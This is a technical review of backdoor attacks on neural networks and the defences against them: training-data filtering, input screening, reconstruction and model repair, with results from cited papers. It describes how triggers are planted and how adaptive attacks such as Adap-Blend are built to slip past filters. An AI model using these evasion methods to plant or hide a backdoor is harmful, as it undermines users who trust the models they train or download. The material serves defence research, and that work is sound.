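# Combining defences against neural network backdoors: filtering data, screening and reconstructing inputs, and repairing the model

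## Backdoors and the places a defender can intervene

A backdoor in a neural network, sometimes called a trojan, is a hidden rule that an attacker plants before the network goes into use. The network handles ordinary inputs correctly but gives the answer the attacker wants whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign, a particular pair of glasses on a face, or a faint pattern across a whole photograph. Testing rarely exposes a backdoor because the user's test data contain no triggers.

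Backdoors are a threat because people rely on others for part of the work of building a neural network. Training takes a great deal of data and computing time, so users gather examples from the internet or outside contributors, pay a cloud service to run the training, or download a finished network and adapt it. A defender can intervene at four points. *Training-data filtering* finds and removes the examples that the attacker altered. *Input screening* accepts or rejects each input at run time. *Input reconstruction* replaces every input with an altered copy meant to keep the content but remove the trigger. *Model repair* changes the trained network's weights so that the backdoor stops working. A defender can combine these stages, but an extra stage helps only if it stops triggers that the others miss, which has to be measured.

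Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, define a backdoor by two conditions that a classifier $f$ meets at once:

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(T(x)) = c(y)$$

Here $x$ is a clean input, $y$ is its correct label, $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger, and $c$ is the rule that picks the attacker's label. In an all-to-one attack, $c$ returns the same target label for every input. In an all-to-all attack, the target label depends on the true class. For example, $c$ may map each class to the next one.

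*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) defines a trigger as any property that an input either has or lacks, which includes triggers that are not added to an existing image. The backdoored network must disagree with an honestly trained one on inputs that have the property, and still reach the accuracy the user demands on held-out data.

### An early example: printed fours

Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, built a backdoor whose trigger was a property of this kind and tried three defences against it. They imagined a system designer who buys a trained network from a vendor without knowing how the vendor trained it. The network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. It had 784 inputs (one for each pixel), a single hidden layer of 300 units, and 10 outputs. The attacker added 864 images of the digit 4 printed in computer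 fonts to the 60,000 handwritten training images, and chose the label for all 864.

Liu and colleagues trained ten such networks, one for each possible label, and an eleventh without a backdoor for comparison. On 152 new printed fours, the ten networks gave the attacker's label 99.2 per cent of the time on average. On 10,000 handwritten digits they were right 97.77 per cent of the time, against 97.97 per cent for the clean network, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

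Their screening defence did not use the purchased network. They trained ten classifiers on clean handwritten digits, one for each digit, and rejected any image that none of the ten accepted. With decision trees as the classifiers, this caught 99.8 per cent of the printed fours but also rejected 12.2 per cent of the genuine handwriting. Support vector machines did worse, catching 72.6 per cent of the printed fours and rejecting 13.4 per cent of the genuine handwriting.

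To repair the model, Liu and colleagues continued training it on clean digits, which overwrites part of what it had learned about printed fours. After 12,000 clean examples, a fifth of the number used in the original training, the network gave the attacker's label to only 5.9 per cent of triggers. Accuracy on handwriting fell by about 2 points, and by about as much in a network that had no backdoor, so a buyer who retrains as a precaution loses this accuracy even when the vendor is honest.

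The reconstruction defence was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then redraws it. This one learned from handwriting, and it poorly redraws anything unlike that handwriting. It disabled 90.2 per cent of the triggers. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.36 percentage points for the backdoored networks and by 1.00 point for the network without a backdoor.

The three defences need different data and access. Retraining needs labelled digits and weights the buyer can change. The decision trees need labelled digits but no access to the network, and the autoencoder needs only unlabelled digits. Liu and colleagues tested each defence separately, so they report no results for a combination.

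These results are now mainly of historical interest. The task was a toy one, and the trigger was an entire image from a different source, which is close to the easiest case for a detector or autoencoder trained only on handwriting. Most later attacks put the trigger on an otherwise normal input. Retraining and the autoencoder may also have worked better than the published averages suggest, because in one of the ten networks the attacker's label was 4, so a printed four that the network read correctly counted as a successful attack. That network alone can add up to ten percentage points to the average attack success rate, which is more than the entire rate that remained after retraining (5.9) or the autoencoder (9.8).

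### How researchers measure attacks and defences

The *poisoning rate* is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added. In the printed-fours experiment it was 864 out of 60,864, or 1.4 per cent. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and an attacker tries to keep it the same as it would have been without the attack.

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that get the output the attacker wants. Authors differ on which inputs to count. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write it as a probability over the whole test set. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, leave out inputs that already belong to the target class $y_t$:

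$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D : y \neq y_t,\ f(T(x)) = y_t\}|}{|\{(x,y) \in D : y \neq y_t\}|}$$

The exclusion removes false successes like those the printed fours produced. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a trigger that does nothing would score around 10 per cent without the exclusion and close to zero with it. The difference matters most when a defence has left only a small ASR. Even with the exclusion, a low ASR does not prove that a model is clean because, as Riaz and Yu point out, an attacker can deliberately weaken a backdoor and select the inputs on which it still works.

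Two further rates describe a defence. The *miss rate* is the share of triggered inputs that a stage fails to stop or, for a whole pipeline, that every stage fails to stop. The *false positive rate* is the share of clean inputs or examples that a stage wrongly flags. The decision trees above had a miss rate of 0.2 per cent and a false positive rate of 12.2 per cent, so either number alone would be misleading.

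### Three routes into a network

An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data, through the training process, or by changing the weights directly. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) assumes an attacker who may use any of the three.

Data poisoning requires the least power, because the attacker only has to contribute some training examples, which the victim then unknowingly trains on. An attacker who controls the training process can also tune the trigger and the weights to each other. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) benchmarks 20 attacks and classifies 12 as needing only the power to alter data and 8 as needing control of training. An attacker who edits the weights of a finished network may leave no trace in the training data. Abbasi and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which the attacker prepares a model that looks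 harmless until a single bit flips in the memory of the machine that runs it.

A backdoor can also pass from one network to another. Gu and colleagues planted one in a classifier for US traffic signs, then retrained the final layers on clean Swedish signs, as someone who had downloaded the model might do. The new network classified 74.9 per cent of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6 per cent of the same signs with the trigger. When the original network had no backdoor, the trigger reduced accuracy much less, from 72.7 to 70.2 per cent. Inspecting the retraining data would not have revealed the backdoor, because none of that data was poisoned.

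It is less clear how often any of this happens outside the laboratory. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) judges poisoning hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. It lists documented attacks on an early chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service. As NIST describes them, these attacks corrupted systems that kept learning from new data after release, and none used a hidden trigger.

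### Triggers and labels

The attack in *BadNets* stamps a small fixed patch on some of the training images and relabels them as the class the attacker wants. On MNIST, a single bright pixel in the corner was enough to serve as a trigger, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On road signs, the trigger was a picture the size of a sticky note, and the backdoored networks classified more than 90 per cent of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

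The Blended attack, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixes a pattern $k$ faintly into the whole image instead of covering part of it:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

The attacker can use a small $\alpha$ in the poisoned training images, so that a person looking through them notices little, and a larger $\alpha$ during the attack, when reliability matters more. Chen and colleagues used a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 images and assumed an attacker who knew neither the model nor the other training data. Adding 115 blended images, a poisoning rate of roughly 0.02 per cent, gave an ASR above 80 per cent. With a picture of sunglasses as the trigger, 57 images were enough for an ASR above 90 per cent.

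Both attacks are *dirty-label*, meaning that the altered images carry labels that do not match what they show. A person who checks the data can spot a stop sign labelled "speed limit", however faint the trigger. A *clean-label* attack avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels correct. It is harder to carry out, because the network can learn the class from its natural features without learning the trigger. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the simple version of this attack worked on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, only when an extreme share of the target class was altered, such as 70 per cent.

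Their own attack, Narcissus, replaces the arbitrary pattern with one that the attacker optimises so that a network treats it as a strong example of the target class. The attacker needs sample images from that class and some loosely related public images, but nothing from the other classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger photograph benchmark, altering 0.05 per cent of the training data gave an ASR of 85.81 per cent, where earlier clean-label attacks reached 1.72 per cent at the same rate. NIST observes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones, but Narcissus is an exception, so a defender cannot count on the poisoned share being large enough to stand out.

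Triggers also differ in whether they stay the same across inputs. The BadNets patch and the Blended pattern are *fixed*, so anyone who recovers the trigger from one image can paste it onto another and change its label. Many defences assume this is possible. WaNet weakens that assumption by bending the whole image along a fixed warping field, which adds no new content and moves existing pixels by an amount people rarely notice. On CIFAR-10, it reached an ASR of 99.55 per cent with a clean accuracy of 94.15 per cent. Nguyen and Tran found that human inspectors misjudged 28 per cent of the clean and warped images they saw, against less than 8 per cent for each of four earlier attacks.

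WaNet also shows how an attacker who controls training can make a backdoor harder to detect. Networks trained only on clean and warped images tended to learn pixel-level side effects of the warping, which allowed Neural Cleanse to detect the backdoor. Neural Cleanse uses *trigger inversion*, which searches for a small input change that sends many inputs to one class and treats it as evidence of a backdoor. The attacker therefore adds a third group of training images, with randomly disturbed warps and correct labels, to make the network respond only to the chosen warp.

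In a fully *input-specific* attack, the trigger is a function of the image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train a generator $g$ that produces a separate pattern $g(x)$ for each input $x$. They also require a pattern made for one image to fail on any other. On CIFAR-10, the matching pattern succeeded on 99.32 per cent of images, while the model still correctly labelled 88.16 per cent of images carrying a pattern made for a different image. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) also varies the trigger by image, using a network to hide a short string of bits in each one as imperceptible noise. These models have no single small pattern that works on every image, so a defence that searches for one will not find it.

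The line between fixed and sample-specific triggers is not sharp. WaNet applies the same warping field to every image, but Wu and colleagues class it as sample-specific because the resulting change in pixel values depends on the image. In practice, a defender needs to know whether a recovered pattern transfers to other images. NIST notes that most existing defences were built for image classifiers and fixed patterns. It also cites a theoretical result that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Every stage in a pipeline therefore relies on an assumption about the trigger, the poisoned examples or the weights, and anyone arguing for combining stages has to show that the stages' assumptions fail on different attacks.

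### Which stages a defender can reach

Filtering, screening and reconstruction are *data-side* stages. They act on training examples or inputs and leave an existing model's weights unchanged, even when they use the model's outputs to make a decision. Model repair is the *model-side* stage. Trigger inversion also works on the model, but as a diagnosis. Defenders can use it to find out that a model needs repair, and some methods then use the recovered trigger in the repair.

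A defender's options depend on what the supplier provides. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) compares users who take data from a third party, users who send their own data to a third-party training service, and users who take a finished model. The attacker has more control in each successive case, and the defender has less. A user who trains on outside data can intervene at any stage. A user of a training service may start with clean data, but filtering it does not help if the service can alter it afterwards. This user is in much the same position as someone who downloads a model, but already has a *clean reference set*, which is a set of trusted examples that the defender can use to calibrate, retrain or test. This is useful because 23 of the 32 defences in *BackdoorBench* require some clean data.

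Later work makes the same distinctions. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), which concerns language models, distinguishes defenders who train on collected data from those who receive the weights of an already trained model. Defenders with only query access can send inputs to a model and read its answers, but they differ in what they see and know. In *ArcGen* (2025), the defender sees a probability for every class and knows roughly what the training data looked like. In *STEP* (2026), a study of audio models, the defender is an outside auditor who sees only the predicted label, which rules out any screening method that relies on the model's confidence.

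Even these defenders usually control what happens to an input before it reaches the model. Li and colleagues give the example of a preprocessing step that the user adds and the attacker cannot alter. The buyer in *Neural Trojans* could be in either of the last two positions below, depending on whether the vendor had locked the weights.

| Defender | Training-data filtering (data-side) | Input screening (data-side) | Input reconstruction (data-side) | Model repair (model-side) |
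|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on third-party data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Downloads a model with its weights | No, unless the supplier also provides the true training set | Yes | Yes | Yes, usually with a clean reference set |
| Has query access only | No | Yes, with methods that need only the model's outputs or the input itself | Yes, if the defender controls the path to the model | No |

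## Filtering the training data

A defender who trains on outside data can try to remove the attacker's examples first. Most filters begin by training a network on the suspect data, because poisoned images are easier to recognise by their representations in that network than by their pixels. A classifier processes an image layer by layer, and the image's *representation* is the list of numbers that a late layer produces. The final layer uses this list to predict the class.

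Poisoned images often stand apart from clean ones in a network's learned representations. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, explain that a trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label, so training amplifies the part of the representation that responds to it. This separates the poisoned images from the clean images with the same label. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, add that the network gives both groups the same label for different reasons. It classifies a clean speed-limit sign by the features of speed-limit signs, but a poisoned stop sign by the features of a stop sign plus the sticker. They poisoned 10 per cent of each MNIST class and found that the same clustering method distinguished poisoned from clean images with 58.6 per cent accuracy on pixels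 and 99.97 per cent on representations.

### Spectral signatures

The filter that Tran and colleagues built handles one label at a time. Suppose $n$ training images carry the label "cat", and $R(x_i)$ is the representation of image $x_i$. The filter computes the mean representation $\hat{R}$, subtracts it from each $R(x_i)$, and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. It then finds the matrix's top right singular vector $v$, which is the direction along which the centred representations spread out most. Each image's score is its squared projection onto that direction:

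$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

For each label, the filter removes the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender's upper estimate of the number of poisons. The defender then trains a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

A small invented example shows why the direction matters. Ten images share a label, two of them are poisoned, and each image's representation has two numbers. The mean representation is (1, 0). Once the mean is subtracted from each representation, the squared first coordinates sum to 40 and the squared second coordinates to 36, so $v$ points along the first coordinate.

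| Images | Representation | After centring | Squared distance from the mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 poisoned | (5, 0) | (4, 0) | 16 | 16 |
| 2 clean | (0, 4) and (0, −4) | (−1, 4) and (−1, −4) | 17 | 1 |
| 4 clean | (0, 1) twice, (0, −1) twice | (−1, 1) twice, (−1, −1) twice | 2 | 1 |
| 2 clean | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

A filter that removed the images furthest from the mean would remove two clean images first. The spectral score is much higher for both poisoned images than for the rest, because they lie on the same side of the mean while the unusual clean images lie in opposite directions. With an estimate of two poisoned images, the spectral filter removes three images, so it also removes a clean one.

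Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which the score separates the groups. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the mean representations of its clean and poisoned images, and let $\sigma^2$ be an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. Separation is guaranteed, up to a small share of errors, if

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

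The means must be about 7.7$\sigma$ apart if 10 per cent of the class is poisoned and about 24.5$\sigma$ apart if 1 per cent is, so the condition for the guarantee becomes harder to meet as the attacker uses fewer poisons.

Tran and colleagues tested their filter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. The triggers were small marks such as a single coloured pixel. The filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the sixteen runs they highlight. In all sixteen, the attack success rate after retraining was within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poisoned images.

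The defender still has to guess how many images are poisoned, and every class loses images whether or not it was attacked. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, ran the filter on a CIFAR-10 training set with no poisoned images. It discarded 15 per cent of the images, and accuracy after retraining was 90.9 per cent instead of 92.0.

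### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues look for two groups instead of one direction. They train a network on the suspect data, record the activations $a_i$ of the last hidden layer for each image, and separate the images by label. They compress each list of activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a standard way of reducing the number of dimensions. The *k*-means algorithm then looks for the two clusters $C_1$ and $C_2$, with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, that minimise

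$$\sum_{i \in C_1} \lVert a_i - \mu_1 \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \in C_2} \lVert a_i - \mu_2 \rVert^2$$

The best split of the ten points in the table above puts the two poisoned images in one cluster and the eight clean images in the other, with a total of 36.

The algorithm returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the defender must also check whether one of them is poisoned. A quick test is to compare their sizes. When Chen and colleagues poisoned 15 per cent of a class, the clusters usually split 85–15, while clean classes split between 50–50 and 70–30. Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well the points fit their own cluster compared with the other one. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned classes scored at least 0.13, but two poisoned ones scored only 0.10 and 0.09.

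The most reliable test also required the most computation. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the images in that cluster. If $l$ images receive their given label and $p$ receive the most common other label, a ratio $l/p$ below 1 suggests poisoning. For the poisoned class of MNIST zeros, the new network assigned 90 per cent of the suspect images to their true class, and the ratio was 0.01. When the same class was clean, the ratio was 15.18.

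These tests work best when poisoned images make up a large share of the class. In the experiments, that share was between 10 and 33 per cent. An attacker who needs only a few dozen poisoned images can stay well below that range.

### What a filter leaves behind

Even an accurate filter can leave enough poisons for a working backdoor. A training set of 50,000 images with a poisoning rate of 1 per cent contains 500 poisons. If a filter finds 95 per cent of them, it removes 475 and leaves 25:

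$$50{,}000 \times 0.01 \times (1 - 0.95) = 25$$

The remaining poisoning rate is about 0.05 per cent. Narcissus and the Blended attack both succeeded at that rate or lower in the experiments described earlier. On CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues obtained an ASR of 69.7 per cent with 50 blended images. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found that four of six attacks reached an ASR close to 100 per cent on the same dataset with 250 poisoned images, or 0.5 per cent.

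Qi and colleagues also measured the ASR after filtering and retraining. Spectral signatures removed 94.4 per cent of 150 clean-label poisons, but the eight or so that remained gave an ASR of 40.8 per cent. With the input-aware attack of Nguyen and Tran, about 18 remaining poisons gave an ASR of 72.4 per cent. By contrast, in one run by Tran and colleagues, 57 poisons remained and the ASR was only 2.0 per cent.

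The share of poisons removed is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter protects the network. Researchers can retrain the network and measure the ASR, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure it and has to allow for the possibility that 25 poisons are enough for the attack to work. Removing more images leaves fewer poisons but also discards more clean data. In most of the tests by Qi and colleagues, spectral signatures already discarded more than 4 per cent of the clean images, or about 2,000, to find at most 150 poisons.

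### Poisons that do not stand apart

Clean-label attacks weaken one of the reasons poisoned images separate from clean ones, because the poisoned images are correctly labelled. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tests spectral signatures on a clean-label attack with 100 poisons among 800 images of the target class. The filter was given the target class and flagged 135 images. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisons, and at best it found about half.

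A filter can still catch poisons that have correct labels. Qi and colleagues tested a clean-label attack that left a clear trace in the representations, and SPECTRE, a later filter that applies robust statistics to them, removed every poison. They then designed attacks to remove that trace by altering only the training data.

The Adap-Blend attack modifies the Blended attack in two ways. First, the attacker adds the trigger to 300 images but gives the target label to only 150 of them. The rest keep their correct labels, so the network cannot rely on the trigger alone to predict the target class and has to combine it with the image's ordinary features. Second, the attacker weakens the trigger during training. Each of the 300 images receives a random half of the trigger's 16 pieces at an opacity of 0.15, while the attack at run time uses the whole pattern at 0.2. The stronger trigger at run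 time compensates for the correctly labelled images, and the varied pieces keep the poisoned images from forming a tight cluster. Adap-Patch applies the same idea to small patches.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled or clean-label poisons. In each filter's column, the first number is the percentage of poisons removed and the second is the ASR (%) after retraining.

| Attack | ASR without a filter | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
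|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9 | 98.0 / 1.3 | 100.0 / 1.1 | 100.0 / 0.8 |
| Blended | 89.0 | 53.8 / 58.6 | 0.0 / 87.8 | 96.4 / 5.7 |
| Input-aware | 97.5 | 87.8 / 72.4 | 30.6 / 69.7 | 99.8 / 7.7 |
| Clean-label | 93.6 | 94.4 / 40.8 | 33.3 / 62.2 | 100.0 / 1.6 |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5 | 13.3 / 62.0 | 0.0 / 76.0 | 6.9 / 69.0 |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5 | 10.0 / 93.1 | 0.0 / 97.5 | 0.0 / 94.8 |

Abbasi and colleagues conclude that classical filters suit patch triggers with wrong labels and struggle with input-specific triggers. The activation-clustering results fit that conclusion, but SPECTRE handled the input-aware attack well. It failed against attacks designed to make poisoned samples hard to separate from clean ones, including one that uses ordinary patches.

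Evading the filters has drawbacks for the attacker. Adap-Blend had a lower ASR than Blended before any filtering, and both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect when the attacker used about 1,000 mislabelled poisons. Using fewer poisons was not enough on its own to evade detection. When Qi and colleagues cut the ordinary Blended attack to 50 poisons, SPECTRE still removed 84 per cent of them and the ASR fell to 8.7 per cent. The correctly labelled images contributed most to the evasion. When the attack used weaker and more varied triggers without these images, SPECTRE removed 67.3 per cent of the poisons. Adding 150 correctly labelled images reduced this to 6.9 per cent, and adding 200 reduced it to zero.

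In *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) filter images by their estimated influence on the model's parameters instead of by their representations. This separated poisoned from clean examples more clearly, raising the silhouette score by 122 per cent on average. Across three datasets and eight attacks, influence-based filtering left an average ASR of 3.8 per cent, compared with 47.2 per cent for filtering by representation. An attacker who knew about the filter might still try to craft poisons whose influence resembles that of clean examples.

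Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, try to recover the trigger itself. Their filter trains a very simple network, which can learn a small trigger but not much about the real classes. For each label, it takes the 20 images that the network classifies correctly with the most confidence and treats them as suspected poisons. It then looks for pixels that influence the network strongly and vary little across those 20 images, because a fixed trigger makes certain pixels vary less than usual across the poisoned images.

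If pasting the resulting pattern onto images of other classes changes their predicted labels often enough, the filter trains a small detector to find the pattern in the rest of the data. Aseervatham and colleagues report that this works even when the attacker poisons many classes. The method needs no clean reference set and also shows the defender what the trigger looks like. But it covers only fixed triggers, such as those of BadNets and Blended, because an input-specific trigger need not leave the same low-variance pixels in every image.

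### Isolating a small part of the data

A defence may not need to sort every image correctly. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), the method of Li and colleagues, needs to identify only a small set of poisoned images with confidence, and it does so by how quickly the network learns them. The connection between a trigger and a label is simpler than that between natural images and their classes, so the training loss usually falls faster on poisoned images. For six of the nine attacks that Li and colleagues examined on CIFAR-10, this loss was almost zero after two passes through the data.

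Simply picking out the images with the lowest loss does not work well, because many clean images are also easy to learn. ABL widens the gap by changing the training objective for the first 20 passes. If $\ell$ is an image's ordinary loss and $\gamma$ is a threshold, usually 0.5, the new loss is

$$\mathrm{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell$$

When an image's loss drops below $\gamma$, the sign of its loss term flips and training pushes the loss back up. This keeps the loss of most clean images near the threshold, while the loss of poisoned images tends to fall below it because the network learns them so quickly. ABL then isolates the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss. In a CIFAR-10 test with BadNets at a 10 per cent poisoning rate, the modified loss raised the share of isolated images that were poisoned from 26 to 100 per cent.

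When Li and colleagues removed these images and retrained the network, the ASR stayed at 100 per cent, because another 9 per cent of the training set was still poisoned. ABL instead uses the isolated images for *unlearning*, which trains the network to do worse on them while it continues to learn the rest. This cut the ASR to 3.04 per cent. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 97.73 to 7.69 per cent, although it was still 16.23 per cent for Blended and 18.46 per cent for the input-aware attack. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might evade ABL by keeping the loss on poisoned images high, but they leave open whether this is possible without controlling the training.

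*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) instead looks for a small set of clean images that defenders without trusted data can use as a reference. The paper first shows that defences can fail when even a few images in such a set are poisoned. One detector found 99.95 per cent of BadNets poisons with 100 clean reference images, but only 3.11 per cent when one of the 100 was poisoned. A repair method called I-BAU left an attack success rate of 12.58 per cent with 1,000 clean images, but 81.82 per cent when eight of the 1,000 were poisoned. A random sample of 1,000 images from a training set with 1 per cent poisoning would contain about ten poisoned images.

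Checking images by hand is an unreliable alternative. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies to examine sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 100 poisoned images in each set. The inspectors missed about 11 per cent of the poisoned images when the attack changed both the image and its label, and more than 86 per cent when it changed only the image.

Meta-Sift relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean data should perform badly on poisoned data. It looks for a subset $B$ of the training set $D$ such that a model trained on $B$ has the highest possible loss on everything left out:

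$$\max_B \sum_{z \in D \setminus B} L(\theta^*(B), z), \qquad \theta^*(B) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{z \in B} L(\theta, z)$$

Here $L$ is the loss on an example $z$, and $\theta$ are the model's parameters. Trying every subset is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts these weights during training. It repeats this with several models and randomly altered copies of the images, averages each image's weights, and keeps the highest-weighted images in each class.

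On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images with no poisons under each of 12 poisoning attacks, some of which were not backdoors. In a further test, the detector that one poison had disabled found 88.54 per cent of BadNets poisons with a reference set chosen this way, compared with 89.27 per cent with a trusted set. Larger selections are less dependable. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, precision against Narcissus stayed high only up to about 2,000 images, or 5 per cent of the data. Meta-Sift can therefore supply a reference set for other stages, but not a clean training set.

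### Training on partitions and voting

Another approach leaves the poisons in the data and limits each one's influence. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into $k$ separate parts and trains one network on each. A fixed hash function assigns each example to a part based on that example alone. At run time the $k$ networks vote. Adding or deleting one training example changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote.

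Let $n_c(x)$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$ on input $x$, and $n_{c'}(x)$ the number for another class $c'$. The prediction cannot change as long as the attacker adds or deletes at most

$$\bar{\rho}(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c(x) - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'}(x) + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

training examples. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ adds one when $c'$ comes earlier in the numbering of classes, because the method breaks ties in favour of the lower number. The division by two reflects the fact that a single changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up. If 30 of 50 networks vote "dog" and 11 vote "cat", the prediction is safe against nine additions or deletions. Altering an existing image counts as a deletion and an addition, so the same margin covers only four altered images.

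The guarantee holds whatever the poisons look like, so it applies to Adap-Blend as much as to BadNets. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes one condition for backdoors, that the trigger must not fool networks trained on clean data. If a sticker covers so much of a stop sign that even clean networks misread it, a stable vote does not help.

Splitting the data lowers accuracy, because each network is trained on only a fraction of it. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the correct prediction for half of the test images against nine additions or deletions in the training data, but clean accuracy was only 70.16 per cent. With 250 parts, the guarantee fell to five changes and clean accuracy to 55.65 per cent. MNIST is much easier to learn from few examples, and splitting it into 1,200 parts gave a guarantee against 448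 changes with 95.85 per cent accuracy.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by reusing each example in several networks in a controlled way. Further improvements may be limited. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand, and shows that partition-and-vote methods come within a constant factor of that limit if they use the most data-efficient learning method.

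Nine changes is far fewer than the 500 poisons in the earlier example, and fewer than the 25 left by a filter with 95 per cent recall. Filtering first does not simply add to the guarantee, because the bound counts every difference between the training set that the voting networks receive and the one they would have received without the attack. A single poison can alter the scores or clusters that a filter computes for a whole class, and so change which clean images the filter removes from many parts.

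## Screening inputs at run time

Defenders can check inputs as they arrive, whether they have already filtered the training data or never had it. A screen gives each input a suspicion score and rejects the input when the score crosses a threshold.

Some screens, such as the decision trees that Liu and colleagues trained on handwriting, measure whether the input itself is unusual. They miss triggers that leave an image looking ordinary. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, tested a detector that looks for signs of tampering in an image's frequency spectrum. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.89 against BadNets but only 0.46 against WaNet. The AUROC is the probability that a random triggered input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5.

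Other screens measure whether the model reacts unusually to the input. The model's prediction for a clean image depends on the whole image, so it should change if the defender alters the image or the network enough. A strong trigger overrides the rest of the image, so the model tends to keep predicting the attacker's label after the same alterations.

### STRIP: blending in other images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turn the reliability of a trigger against the attacker. Their screen handles each input $x$ in four steps:

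1. Draw $N$ clean images at random from a held-out set.
2. Blend each of them with $x$ to make $N$ altered copies.
3. Run the model on every copy and compute the entropy of its prediction, which is high when the model spreads probability over several classes and low when it is sure of one.
4. Average the entropies and reject $x$ if the average is at or below the threshold.

If $p_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$ on the $n$th copy, the score is

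$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}$$

In one MNIST example, Gao and colleagues blended a handwritten 8 separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the model's prediction varied. When the same 8 had a small white square on it, the model predicted 7, the attacker's target, every time.

The table works through the score with invented probabilities for four blends. Each cell lists the classes that received any probability.

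| Blend | Clean image | Entropy | Triggered image | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.52 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Average | | 0.97 | | 0.08 |

In a real test on CIFAR-10, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Gao and colleagues fitted a normal curve to these scores and set the threshold at 0.28, because the curve predicts that 1 per cent of clean images score below that value. With this threshold, the clean image in the table would pass and the triggered one would not.

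With that threshold and 100 blends per input, STRIP missed none of 2,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST, it missed 1.85 per cent of images with the white square at the same false positive rate. The defender needs the model's class probabilities and some clean images, labelled or not. Ten blends were enough on traffic signs, where screening added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 that the model took for an ordinary prediction.

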